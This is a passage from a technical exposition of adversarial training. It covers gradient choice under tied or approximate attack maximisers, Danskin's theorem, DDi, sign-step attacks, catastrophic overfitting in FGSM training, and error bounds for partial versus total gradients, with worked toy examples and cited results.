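If p is nonzero, −p/‖p‖ is the direction of steepest descent. For any unit vector h, the slope is the largest of the products hᵀg. This is at least hᵀp, because p is an average of the gradients g, and hᵀp is at least −‖p‖. The direction −p/‖p‖ reaches this limit. If p is zero, no direction has a negative slope, as at θ = 0 in the example of |θ|.

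In the two-attack example, the hull is the line segment from (1, −2) to (1, 2), and its shortest vector is the midpoint, (1, 0). A plain average of the gradients gives the same vector here, but it doesn't work in general. With the gradients (1, 4) and (1, −1), the plain average is (1, 1.5), and a step against it raises the second loss at a rate of 0.5. The shortest vector is again (1, 0), with weights of 0.2 on the first gradient and 0.8 on the second.

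Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, write the method out for a training batch. One update goes as follows:

1. Run PGD M times on each example in the batch, from different starting points, to get M perturbations of each.
2. For each m from 1 to M, apply the m-th perturbation to every example and compute the gradient of the average loss in θ, with the perturbations held fixed.
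3. Find the weights that make the weighted average of these M gradients as short as possible.
4. Divide the resulting vector by its length and take a step against it.

The third step takes little compute because it needs only the inner products between the M gradients. Most of the compute goes to the M attacks and the M backward passes, so with M = 10 an update takes about ten times as much compute as in ordinary adversarial training. DDi only combines partial gradients from several attacks, without differentiating through any of them.

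The method also makes two simplifications. First, it treats all M perturbations as tied, although PGD returns perturbations with slightly different losses. This may be reasonable, because at a near-tie the second-strongest attack should influence the step. Second, it uses only M of the possible combinations of perturbations across a batch. If each of K examples has M tied perturbations, there are M^K ways to choose one for each example, and every choice can give a different gradient. Latorre and colleagues prove conditions under which a finite set of perturbations is enough to find the steepest direction, but the perturbations from a few PGD runs may not meet them.

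### What DDi gained

Latorre and colleagues report that DDi found better directions than PGD. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training, and training was more stable. In the abstract of their accepted version, they restrict the early gain to networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs by their mean and spread over the current batch. For networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, PGD training still gave better results. They concede that current theory can't explain this.

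That is a large exception, because residual networks, the family that includes Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, usually combine ReLUs with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation also takes training outside the theory because it makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of the other images in the batch, so the worst perturbation of each image can no longer be found separately. Cevher's lecture compares the two methods on a small synthetic problem over 50 iterations and on a ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, over 200 passes through CIFAR-10. He adds that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter".

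Raina and colleagues, who include Cevher, later tried DDi on text classifiers, and their results suggest caution about any comparison between DDi and PGD. They trained DeBERTa, a language model commonly used for classification, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and tested it with attacks that swap words or characters. The model trained with DDi looked about three times as robust as an ordinary one, but it was also almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. This hampers the attacks, which search for changes that slightly lower that confidence, because almost no change has a visible effect.

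They therefore gave the attacker a simple countermeasure. The attacker divides the model's output scores by a constant fitted to a validation set, which brings the confidence back to a reasonable range. It then searches for adversarial examples on this rescaled copy and uses them against the original model. Almost all of the apparent gain disappeared. The table gives percentages for PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. "Normalised" means that every update divides the gradient by its length, as the last step of DDi does.

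| Training method | Mean confidence on clean text | Accuracy under PWWS | Accuracy under PWWS after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1 | 20.4 | not reported |
| Ordinary, normalised | 99.96 | 53.0 | 21.4 |
| PGD | 97.6 | 26.7 | not reported |
| PGD, normalised | 99.96 | 64.5 | 25.2 |
| DDi | 99.97 | 61.1 | 23.1 |

Normalisation alone had raised the accuracy of an ordinary model from 20.4% to 53.0%, without adversarial training. When Raina and colleagues removed normalisation from DDi, the model's mean confidence on clean text fell back to 97.0%. Normalisation probably raises confidence because it keeps every gradient at length one, so the model's output scores keep growing. Without it, gradients normally shrink as the model comes to fit its training data, which slows that growth.

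After rescaling, DDi did slightly worse than PGD, by about as much as results varied between runs. So in these experiments DDi's apparent benefit came from the length of its steps, and its choice of direction brought no visible benefit. Raina and colleagues did not repeat the test on images, so it doesn't overturn the CIFAR-10 result. But the shortest vector in a convex hull is never longer than the gradients it averages, and normalisation changes the length again. A comparison meant to isolate the direction of the step has to control for both effects on length.

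### Progress without descent at every step

Ordinary training may already get much of the benefit of DDi because it averages gradients over a batch. Suppose that each of the 128 examples in a batch has two equally strong attacks, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), and that training is equally likely to find either one, depending on the random start. The second coordinates mostly cancel, so the average gradient is close to (1, 0). In more than 99% of such batches, a small step against this average lowers the robust loss.

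The cancellation depends on the symmetry of the example. With gradients (1, 4) and (1, −1), an attack that finds the two maxima equally often gives an average gradient close to (1, 1.5), which is not a descent direction.

Optimisation theory has a more general answer, which is that training doesn't need a descent direction at every step. Suppose first that the loss is convex in θ for each fixed δ. Let δ* be any maximiser at θ, tied or not, and g the gradient there. Then for every other parameter vector θ′,

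φ(θ′) ≥ L(θ′, δ*) ≥ L(θ, δ*) + gᵀ(θ′ − θ) = φ(θ) + gᵀ(θ′ − θ)

The first inequality holds because δ* is still allowed at θ′, the second follows from convexity, and the equality holds because δ* is a maximiser at θ. A vector g that satisfies this for every θ′ is a subgradient of φ. So the partial gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient, even when its negative is not a descent direction.

If θ′ has a lower robust loss than θ, then by the inequality gᵀ(θ′ − θ) is negative. The step along −g therefore makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction of θ′, so a short enough step brings the parameters closer to θ′, even if the loss rises. In the two-attack example, the point (−1, 0) has a robust loss of −1. The step from the origin to (−0.1, −0.2) raised the robust loss to 0.3 but reduced the distance to (−1, 0) from 1 to 0.92.

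The next update corrects this. At (−0.1, −0.2) the second attack is stronger, and its gradient is (1, −2). Another step of 0.1 leads to (−0.2, 0), where the robust loss is −0.2. Two steps along (−1, 0) would have ended at the same point.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the convex case in a proof about fitting a normal distribution to data under attack. The loss is convex for every perturbation, so the gradient at the worst perturbation is a subgradient, and any parameters that make it zero give a global minimum. Solving for these parameters shows that the fitted mean equals the true mean of the data.

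The loss of a neural network is not convex in θ, but weak convexity is enough. A function φ is weakly convex if adding a large enough parabola makes it convex, so that φ(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ‖² is convex for some ρ ≥ 0. The function −½θ² is weakly convex with ρ = 1, and |θ| is with any ρ ≥ 0. The function −|θ| is not weakly convex, because adding a parabola cannot remove its upward-pointing corner.

Suppose that for every δ in S, the gradient of L in θ changes at a rate of at most ρ. Then L(θ, δ) + (ρ/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ for each δ. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ is weakly convex with the same ρ. The partial gradient at any maximiser now satisfies a slightly weaker inequality:

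φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + gᵀ(θ′ − θ) − (ρ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

Since φ itself may rise during training, the convergence proof follows a smoothed version of it, the Moreau envelope:

E(θ) = min over z of φ(z) + ρ‖z − θ‖²

E(θ) is the minimum of φ(z) + ρ‖z − θ‖² over all z. If z is the minimizer, the gradient of E at θ is 2ρ(θ − z), which is also a subgradient of φ at z. So if the gradient of E is small, θ is close to a point that is nearly stationary for φ.

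After an update to θ − ηg, the old z is still available, which gives

E(θ − ηg) ≤ E(θ) + 2ρη·gᵀ(z − θ) + ρη²‖g‖²

The weak-convexity inequality, together with the fact that z minimises a strongly convex function, shows that gᵀ(z − θ) is at most −ρ‖z − θ‖². If the gradients are no longer than G, it follows that

E(θ − ηg) ≤ E(θ) − (η/2)‖∇E(θ)‖² + ρη²G²

For small η, the second term outweighs the third unless ∇E is already small. With random batches, the inequality holds on average. Summing it over T updates, with η proportional to 1/√T, shows that the average squared gradient of E falls in proportion to 1/√T. Damek Davis and Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy published this argument in 2018. It gives the same rate as the guarantee of Sinha and colleagues, but applies to the envelope instead of φ and doesn't need a unique maximiser.

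In the two-attack example with ρ = 1, the step from the origin raises φ from 0 to 0.3 but lowers the envelope from −0.25 to −0.31.

The corollary is false, but the algorithm it was meant to justify is still guaranteed to converge if the gradient of the loss in θ changes at a bounded rate for every perturbation, the gradients are bounded, φ is bounded below, and the attack finds a global maximiser. If the attack instead always comes within κ of the largest loss, the same proof works with an extra term of 4ρκ in the bound on the average squared gradient. The guarantee is only of convergence to a nearly stationary point, which need not be a good minimum.

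### Kinks from the network itself

ReLU networks violate the first assumption. For example, a single ReLU with weight θ, input 1 and target 1 has squared loss (max(0, θ) − 1)². The loss is constant for negative θ, so its slope drops abruptly from 0 to −2 as θ increases past zero. Adding a parabola can't remove this drop, so the loss isn't weakly convex even without an attack.

Liang and colleagues give a more general form of Danskin's theorem for losses with kinks. It replaces gradients with generalised gradients, which form a set at a kink, and takes the convex hull of these sets over all the maximisers. They conclude that one optimal perturbation is enough to obtain a subgradient of φ, but a suboptimal one can be useless. In their example, a one-layer ReLU network trains on a single data point, x = 0 with target 0. For a positive weight θ and perturbations of up to 1, the worst perturbation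 is 1, where the loss is θ² and its derivative is 2θ. The unperturbed point is also stationary for the attack, and if the attack stays there, the gradient in θ is zero and training stops.

The general formula is exact when the kinks point downwards, like the one in |θ|. When they point upwards, the hull can contain vectors that are not subgradients of φ. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will never land on a kink. This is reasonable if the perturbation is chosen in advance, but an attack computes the perturbation from θ, and a loss often has its maximum exactly at a kink.

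Consider the loss

L(θ, δ) = ½θ − |δ − θ|, with δ between −1 and 1

Two ReLUs are enough to compute the absolute value. For every θ inside the range, the unique maximiser is δ = θ, where the loss has its kink. The robust loss is φ(θ) = ½θ, with slope ½. If the attack stops a distance c short and returns δ = θ − c, the attained loss is ½θ − c, which is almost the maximum when c is small. But the derivative in θ with δ held fixed is ½ − 1 = −½, so the update raises θ and makes the robust loss worse, however small c is. If the attack overshoots by c, the derivative is 1½ instead. In both cases δ moves at the same rate as θ, and the response term, which accounts for this movement, brings the derivative back to ½.

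## What does the shortcut leave out when the attack takes sign steps?

In the kinked example above, the response term corrected a wrong gradient because the perturbation moved with θ. Signed steps remove that correction. Suppose the attack on the same loss starts at δ = 0 and takes an even number of signed steps of size 0.1, enough to reach the maximiser at δ = θ and then step back and forth across it. It ends at the multiple of 0.2 nearest to θ, so it returns 0.2 at both θ = 0.25 and θ = 0.26. There dδ/dθ is zero, and the partial and total gradients are both −½, while the slope of the robust loss is +½.

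When FGSM or signed PGD attacks a network, the response term is also exactly zero at almost every θ, however far the attack is from the true maximum.

### Why the perturbation stays put

The random start δ₀ is held fixed and doesn't depend on θ. The first step adds α times the sign of each coordinate of the input gradient. If a coordinate equals 0.3 at θ, it stays positive for all parameters close enough to θ, so its sign stays +1. If no coordinate is exactly zero, all the signs stay the same near θ, and so does δ₁. The second step then starts from a perturbation that is constant near θ, and the same argument applies to each later step, up to δ_K.

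The chain rule gives the same result:

dδₖ₊₁/dθ = C · (dδₖ/dθ + α · 0)

The zero is the derivative of the sign function. C is the derivative of clipping, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate inside its limits and a 0 for each clipped one. Since dδ₀/dθ = 0, every later derivative is zero too.

The exceptions are parameters at which some coordinate of the gradient changes sign or a ReLU's input is exactly zero. For networks built from the usual operations, these parameters form boundaries with no volume, which divide the parameter space into regions where the perturbation is constant. There can be a great many regions, since FGSM has 2³⁰⁷² possible sign patterns for one CIFAR-10 image.

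In *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) derive the zero derivative for the one-step attack from the same two facts, that the start is fixed and the sign function is flat. They present it as an approximation, but it is exact away from the boundaries.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and noted that the derivative of the sign function is "zero or undefined everywhere". The training gradient therefore contains no information about how the attack changes with the parameters.

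They also tried attacks without this limitation. One rotated the input by a small angle towards the gradient, and another added a scaled copy of the gradient. Both are differentiable, so training could account for how the attack changes with the model. Neither regularised the model nearly as well as FGSM, which they suggested may be because these adversarial examples are easier to classify.

This is weak evidence against the response term. The trial changed both the attack and the derivative, and the paper gives no figures for it. "Regularise" also refers mainly to errors on clean images. Training a maxout network (a type of network with piecewise linear units) with FGSM had lowered its error on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A fair test would train twice with the same differentiable attack, once with the response term and once without it.

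### The jumps between regions

Inside a region, the partial gradient is the exact derivative of the attained loss. At a boundary, though, the perturbation changes abruptly, and the attained loss can jump. Along a path from θ₀ to θ₁,

A(θ₁) − A(θ₀) = (partial gradient, integrated along the path) + (sum of the jumps crossed)

Neither the partial nor the total gradient contains the jumps.

A jump in the perturbation doesn't always cause a jump in the loss. Suppose one coordinate of the gradient at the unperturbed input passes through zero, so that FGSM flips that coordinate of δ from −ε to ε. If the loss is linear in δ, the flip changes it by 2ε times that gradient coordinate, which is zero at the boundary. The loss doesn't jump in logistic regression either, where Goodfellow and colleagues show that FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation. When a weight wᵢ passes through zero, that coordinate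 of the perturbation flips, but it reduces the margin by ε|wᵢ|, which has a kink at zero but no jump. For FGSM, jumps in the loss therefore come from its curvature in δ, which also makes a one-step attack inaccurate.

The following loss has a large jump:

L(θ, δ) = (θ − 1)δ + δ³, with δ between −1 and 1 and θ between 0 and 2

The slope of the loss in δ at δ = 0 is θ − 1, so FGSM with ε = 1 returns −1 when θ is below 1, giving a loss of −θ, and +1 when θ is above 1, giving a loss of θ. The attained loss jumps from −1 to 1 as θ increases past 1.

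When θ is above 0.25, the worst perturbation is δ = 1 and the robust loss is θ. When θ is smaller, the worst perturbation is δ = −√((1 − θ)/3) and the loss is 2((1 − θ)/3)^(3/2), which falls from 0.385 at θ = 0 to 0.25 at θ = 0.25. The minimum robust loss is therefore 0.25, at θ = 0.25.

Training now starts from θ = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.04. The attack returns δ = −1, although δ = 1 would give a higher loss. The partial gradient in θ is δ, or −1, so each update raises θ by 0.04, which lowers the attained loss and raises the robust loss by the same amount. After twelve updates θ is 0.98, the attained loss is −0.98 and the robust loss is 0.98. The next update moves θ across the boundary to 1.02, where the attack returns δ = 1 and the gradient changes sign. From then on θ alternates between 0.98 and 1.02.

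The response term is zero at every θ on this route, so leaving it out cannot have caused the failure. The updates lower the loss at δ = −1, which raises it at δ = 1. The attack keeps returning −1 because the slope at its starting point still points toward −1.

Replacing sign(g) with tanh(g/0.1) makes the attack differentiable. This smooth curve has nearly the same values except when g is close to zero. The jump becomes a steep slope, which the total gradient includes. Training on the total gradient from θ = 0.5 then stops at about θ = 0.77, just short of the slope, where the robust loss is also 0.77. With the sharper curve tanh(g/0.01), training stops at about θ = 0.96. Training on the total gradient reaches the lowest attained loss nearby, which lies just before the jump.

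A stronger attack helps even when the update holds it fixed. Suppose PGD takes many small signed steps from a random start. At θ = 0.5, it reaches the worst perturbation, δ = 1, from starts above δ = 0.41, and a lower peak at δ = −0.41 from the others. With one start per update, the average gradient is zero at θ ≈ 0.49. If each update instead uses two starts and keeps the result with the higher loss, training settles at θ = 0.25, the robust optimum.

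### Degenerate minima in ImageNet models

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) described the same failure in large networks. They argue that one-step adversarial training of a flexible model has at least two kinds of global minimum. In one, no allowed perturbation causes a high loss. In the other, which they call degenerate, the loss is so curved near the data that the one-step attack returns harmless perturbations even though damaging ones exist.

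Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a version of the image classifier Inception v3 that Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet with a one-step attack, a relative of FGSM that steps towards the class the model considers least likely. On 1,000 test images, the loss from this attack was 19% of the loss from an iterative attack for an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations was also lower for the adversarially trained model, at 0.02 compared with 0.13. Its input gradient predicted the loss further away poorly, but had not vanished. The gradient's average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary model.

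Error rates on perturbations from another model support this reading. The adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of images under its own one-step attack, but 36.3% when the perturbations came from an undefended Inception v4. A network that had learned to resist perturbations of this size should not do worse on those from another model.

Tramèr and colleagues correctly say that training can reach the degenerate minimum because the parameters affect the quality of the attack as well as the loss. With sign steps, the gradient does not include the parameters' effect on the attack, so it cannot favor parameters for weakening the attack. The cubic example shows that training can still end up with a weak attack.

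Their remedy was to add perturbations computed on other, fixed models. These don't depend on θ, so they have no response term and cause no jumps. The resulting networks were more robust to perturbations transferred from models not used in training. But Mądry and colleagues point out that PGD still reliably defeats these networks when it has access to their parameters. Removing the dependence on θ is therefore not enough if the perturbations are weak against the model being trained.

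### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named a sudden version of this failure "catastrophic overfitting". During FGSM training, accuracy under PGD rises for a while and then drops to zero, even on the training data. Catastrophic overfitting probably also explains why the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, described earlier, had no robustness to PGD.

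Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Within a single pass through the data, around the 23rd, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the one-step FGSM attack had been nearly as strong as PGD, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% above the FGSM loss.

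Wong and colleagues found that a random start can prevent the collapse. They proposed that training needs perturbations from the whole allowed range, whereas FGSM from a zero start produces only the corners of that range, where every colour value changes by plus or minus ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD and moving each result to a corner before the update. The table compares these training attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It gives the accuracy of networks trained without early stopping under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

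| Attack used in training | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 0.00 | Wong and colleagues |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 46.06 | Wong and colleagues |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 0.00 | Wong and colleagues |
| Ten steps | 50.48 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| Ten steps, then moved to a corner | 50.64 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |

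Corner perturbations are therefore harmless in themselves if the attack takes several steps to reach them. Every attack in the table uses signed steps, so the response term is zero almost everywhere in all five rows. It therefore can't explain why robust accuracy ranges from 0% to about 50%. The rows do differ in how well the attack approximates the maximum.

The random start seems to work by shortening the perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion calculate that a step of 10/255 from a random start, followed by clipping, gives a perturbation about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. When they trained with that plain step, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start (both with early stopping). A shorter perturbation stays closer to the input, where a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate.

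A random start only postpones the problem. With it, FGSM training worked up to ε = 9/255 but collapsed to 0% at 10/255. Training for longer can also lead to collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th.

In another experiment, *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a network with plain FGSM, without random starts, and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever overfitting appeared. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. PGD with signed steps, like FGSM, has no response term, so the recovery must come from the stronger attack.

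### Explanations and remedies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what happens inside the network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a particular answer. On this account, the network overfits to a trigger, presumably the FGSM perturbation. That would fit the high accuracy under FGSM, because the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, which can then reveal the label to the network.

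Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examines the parameters instead. He retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM and saved it every 100 batches, along with a running average of its weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The model with averaged weights stayed robust throughout.

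Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths from after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its value. Because he recomputed the attack, these losses include the jumps. If the result holds, even a derivative that included the jumps would do little to move the weights back toward the average, because the attained loss hardly changes in that direction.

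The result needs replication. It comes from a single-author preprint, and the near-constant loss is hard to reconcile with the doubling of FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw at the collapse.

*SORA* (2026) sorts the remedies into those that add randomness, add a penalty to the loss, or adapt the attack's step size during training. GradAlign (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) penalises differences in direction between the input gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point nearby. This keeps the loss close to linear. The derivative of the penalty with respect to θ contains the mixed second derivatives ∂²L/∂δ∂θ that the sign function removes from the attack's derivative. But the penalty uses them to keep the one-step attack accurate, while the response term would use them to lower the attained loss, even by making the attack worse.

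In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FGSM from a random start reached 45.5% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 and 21.8% at ε = 16/255. GradAlign raised these to 47.3% and 26.0%, but each pass through CIFAR-10 took 75 seconds instead of 23.

Other methods change where the attack starts. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods, includes FGSM-PGI, which starts from gradient information saved earlier in training. This starting point depends on earlier parameters but not the current ones, so the response term is still zero. The benchmark also includes LIET, which removes label information during training, and FGSM-PCO, which treats the problem as bilevel.

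Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops too far. He combined the reset with a one-step method that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. This method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset but in none with it, and with the reset it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The reset doesn't fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

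### Normalised steps

When the limit on a perturbation is its Euclidean (ℓ2) length instead of the change to each colour value, attacks usually divide the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. One step of size ε from the unperturbed input gives

δ = ε · g₀/‖g₀‖

where g₀ is the input gradient at the start. This direction turns gradually as θ changes, so the perturbation moves with it. Write u for g₀/‖g₀‖ and g₁ for the input gradient at the perturbation that the attack returns. The response term is

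(ε/‖g₀‖) · (dg₀/dθ)ᵀ · (g₁ − (uᵀg₁)u)

The last bracket is the part of g₁ at right angles to the step. It is zero if the loss is linear in δ or if the step lands on the exact maximiser. Otherwise the response term is generally not zero.

For example, let L(θ, δ) = δ₁ + θδ₂ + δ₂², with δ of length at most 1. At θ = 0.75, the input gradient at δ = 0 is (1, 0.75), so an attack that takes one step of length 1 in that direction returns (0.8, 0.6). The partial gradient is δ₂ = 0.6. The derivative of the perturbation with respect to θ is (−0.384, 0.512), and the input gradient at the returned point is (1, 1.95). Their dot product, 0.614, is the response term, so the total gradient is 1.214, about twice the partial gradient. An FGSM attack with ε = 1 on the same loss returns (1, 1) for every θ near 0.75, so its response term is zero and its partial and total gradients are both 1.

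## How far off is the gradient when the attack stops early?

The one-step attack in the last example moves smoothly with θ. The exact worst perturbation for that loss is about (0.357, 0.934), so the slope of the robust loss is 0.934. The partial gradient of 0.6 is 0.33 too low, and the total gradient of 1.214 is 0.28 too high. A single step leaves this attack too far from the maximum for either gradient to be accurate. Closer to a well-behaved maximum, the total gradient is more accurate than the partial gradient.

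### The size of the two errors

Suppose the loss is smooth, has a single maximiser δ*(θ) in the interior of S, and curves downwards in every direction at that point. The attack returns δ(θ), which differs from the maximiser by e = δ(θ) − δ*(θ).

By Danskin's theorem, ∇φ is the derivative ∂L/∂θ at δ*. The partial gradient is the same derivative at δ, so to first order

partial gradient − ∇φ ≈ (∂²L/∂θ∂δ) e

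Halving the miss halves the error.

For the total gradient it is easier to start from the loss itself. The loss is flat at its peak, so an attack that misses by e falls short of the maximum by an amount of order ‖e‖²:

φ(θ) − A(θ) ≈ ½ eᵀHe

Here H is the downward curvature of the loss at the peak, the negative of its second derivative in δ. The total gradient is the derivative of A, so its error is minus the derivative of this shortfall:

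total gradient − ∇φ ≈ −(de/dθ)ᵀHe + (terms of order ‖e‖²)

The factor de/dθ is the difference between the derivatives of the attack's result and the true maximiser with respect to θ. If the attack's derivative converges to the maximiser's as the attack improves, de/dθ shrinks along with e, and the error is roughly proportional to ‖e‖².

Without that convergence, the total gradient is no better than the partial one. For example, signed steps of decreasing size can bring δ as close to δ* as we like, but the resulting δ stays constant under small changes in θ, so de/dθ never shrinks.

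Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, prove these error bounds. They treat an inner minimisation, but reversing the sign of the loss turns it into a maximisation. They make two assumptions:

- The second derivatives of the loss that involve δ change at a bounded rate.
- For every θ, the best δ is unique, lies in the interior of the allowed set and is a differentiable function of θ.

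They call the faster convergence of the total gradient "super-efficiency".

### A quadratic example

The interior example from the discussion of Danskin's theorem satisfies both assumptions:

L(θ, δ) = ½(θ − 1)² + θδ − ½δ², with δ between −2 and 2 and θ between 0 and 1

The worst perturbation is δ* = θ, the slope of the robust loss is 2θ − 1, and the robust optimum is θ = 0.5. Now let the attack run plain gradient ascent from δ = 0 with step size 0.5. Each step covers half of the remaining distance to θ, so after K steps

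δ = θ(1 − q), where q = 0.5^K

The partial gradient is θ − 1 + δ = (2 − q)θ − 1. The response term is the product of ∂L/∂δ = qθ and dδ/dθ = 1 − q. Adding it to the partial gradient gives the total gradient, (2 − q²)θ − 1. The true gradient is 2θ − 1, so the error is −qθ for the partial gradient and −q²θ for the total gradient.

The table gives the values at θ = 0.8, where the robust loss is 0.34 and its slope is 0.6.

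| Attack steps | Attained loss | Partial gradient | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.400 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.335 | 0.500 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 0.339 | 0.550 | 0.597 |

Training settles where the gradient it uses is zero. With a one-step attack, this happens at θ = 0.667 for the partial gradient and θ = 0.571 for the total gradient. The robust loss is 0.278 at the first point and 0.255 at the second, compared with 0.250 at the optimum. With a three-step attack, training settles at θ = 0.533 with the partial gradient and θ = 0.504 with the total gradient.

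For θ between 0.5 and 0.667, the partial gradient of the one-step attack has the wrong sign. At θ = 0.6 it is −0.1, so an update raises θ even though the robust loss has a slope of +0.2. Stopping the attack early can therefore break the descent guarantee even without ties, kinks or local maxima. The guarantee holds as long as the gradient error is smaller than ‖∇φ‖, which is easiest to satisfy far from the optimum.

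Training with the total gradient ends closer to the robust optimum here because the attack converges to an interior peak and its derivative converges too. In the first toy example, the same result was a coincidence.

### Taking more steps instead

In the table, the total gradient after one step equals the partial gradient after two, and the total gradient after two steps equals the partial gradient after four. Ablin and colleagues prove this doubling for least-squares problems. They also consider gradient descent on any strongly convex inner problem, where each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most some r below 1. The partial gradient's error then falls in proportion to r^K, where K is the number of steps, and the total gradient's error falls in proportion to K·r^(2K).

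Ablin and colleagues cite a standard estimate that differentiating through a computation multiplies the compute required by about 2 to 3. Instead of differentiating through K attack steps, one could therefore use the same compute to run 2K to 3K steps and take the partial gradient, whose error would then be at least about as small. This also avoids storing the intermediate results. Ablin and colleagues recommend the partial gradient in this setting, but caution that their analysis describes behaviour only after many steps.

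When the search converges slowly, the recommendation reverses in favor of the total gradient. If the inner loss is as flat around its optimum as a fourth power, the error after K steps falls in proportion to K^(−3/2) for the partial gradient and K^(−3) for the total gradient. Making the error a thousand times smaller then takes a hundred times as many steps with the partial gradient, but only ten times as many with the total gradient.

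The experiments agree with this analysis. In ridge regression and regularised logistic regression, the total gradient's error fell about twice as fast per step as the partial gradient's. In training on a full problem, averaging probability distributions under a measure from optimal transport, the total gradient gave a lower final error for a given number of inner steps, but the partial gradient was better for a given amount of computing time.

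Ablin and colleagues study a third estimate, which replaces the derivative of the attack with a formula for the derivative of the exact maximiser, H⁻¹(∂²L/∂δ∂θ), evaluated at the perturbation the attack returned. In the quadratic example, this gives the correct slope of 2θ − 1 after any number of steps, even none. In general, its error is proportional to ‖e‖². But it requires solving a linear system with one unknown for each entry of the perturbation, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and it was numerically unstable in the optimal-transport problem.

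If the outer problem is strongly convex, the excess loss at the end of training is proportional to the square of the gradient's error. When training uses random batches, making the gradient more accurate doesn't help once the error from the attack is smaller than the noise from sampling the batch.

### Maximisers at the limit

Assuming an interior maximiser excludes a common case in adversarial training, where the worst perturbation pushes a colour value to its limit. That colour value contributes no error to either gradient if the attack reaches the limit, but if the attack stops just short, the total gradient can be much less accurate than the partial one.

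For the loss L(θ, δ) = θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, the worst perturbation at θ = 1 is δ = 1, and the robust loss has slope 1. Three plain gradient steps of size 0.3 from δ = 0 give δ = 0.9θ. At θ = 1, the partial gradient, which holds δ fixed, is 0.9, close to the correct slope. The total gradient, which includes the dependence of δ on θ, is 1.8, because the attained loss is 0.9θ². A fourth step would take δ past the limit, clipping would return it to 1, and both gradients would then equal 1.

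This is because the loss still has a slope at a maximiser on the boundary. The shortfall in the loss is therefore proportional to the attack's distance from the maximiser instead of the square of that distance, and the shortfall's derivative with respect to θ doesn't become small as the distance does. In this example, the true maximiser stays at 1 for every θ near 1, while the truncated attack still changes with θ.

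When an attack is confined to a box, some colour values may end at their limits, some in the interior and some on the way to a limit. So even for a smooth attack, the total gradient is not guaranteed to be more accurate. Ablin and colleagues suggest extending their analysis to non-smooth problems, which would include such constraints, but they don't do so.

### A small gap in the loss

After three steps at θ = 0.8, the attack in the quadratic example has reached a loss of 0.335, which is 98.5% of the maximum of 0.34, but the partial gradient is still 17% too low. Near a smooth peak, an attack whose loss is τ below the maximum is at a distance from the peak proportional to √τ, so the error in the partial gradient is also proportional to √τ.

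Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss under PGD levels off after a few iterations. A flat loss curve is good evidence that further steps will add little to the loss, but weaker evidence that the gradient with respect to θ has stopped changing.

The quadratic example contradicts a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximisers in *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (Osinenko, 2025), which states that an attack within τ of the maximum loss gives a slope within τ of the true one. In the example, the error in the slope is √(2τ), which is far larger than τ when τ is small. A gap of 0.005 in the loss gives an error of 0.1 in the slope.

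Even the square-root relationship requires a single smooth peak. In the earlier examples with near-ties and kinks, the gap in the loss could be arbitrarily small while the gradient pointed the wrong way.

### The argument for local maxima

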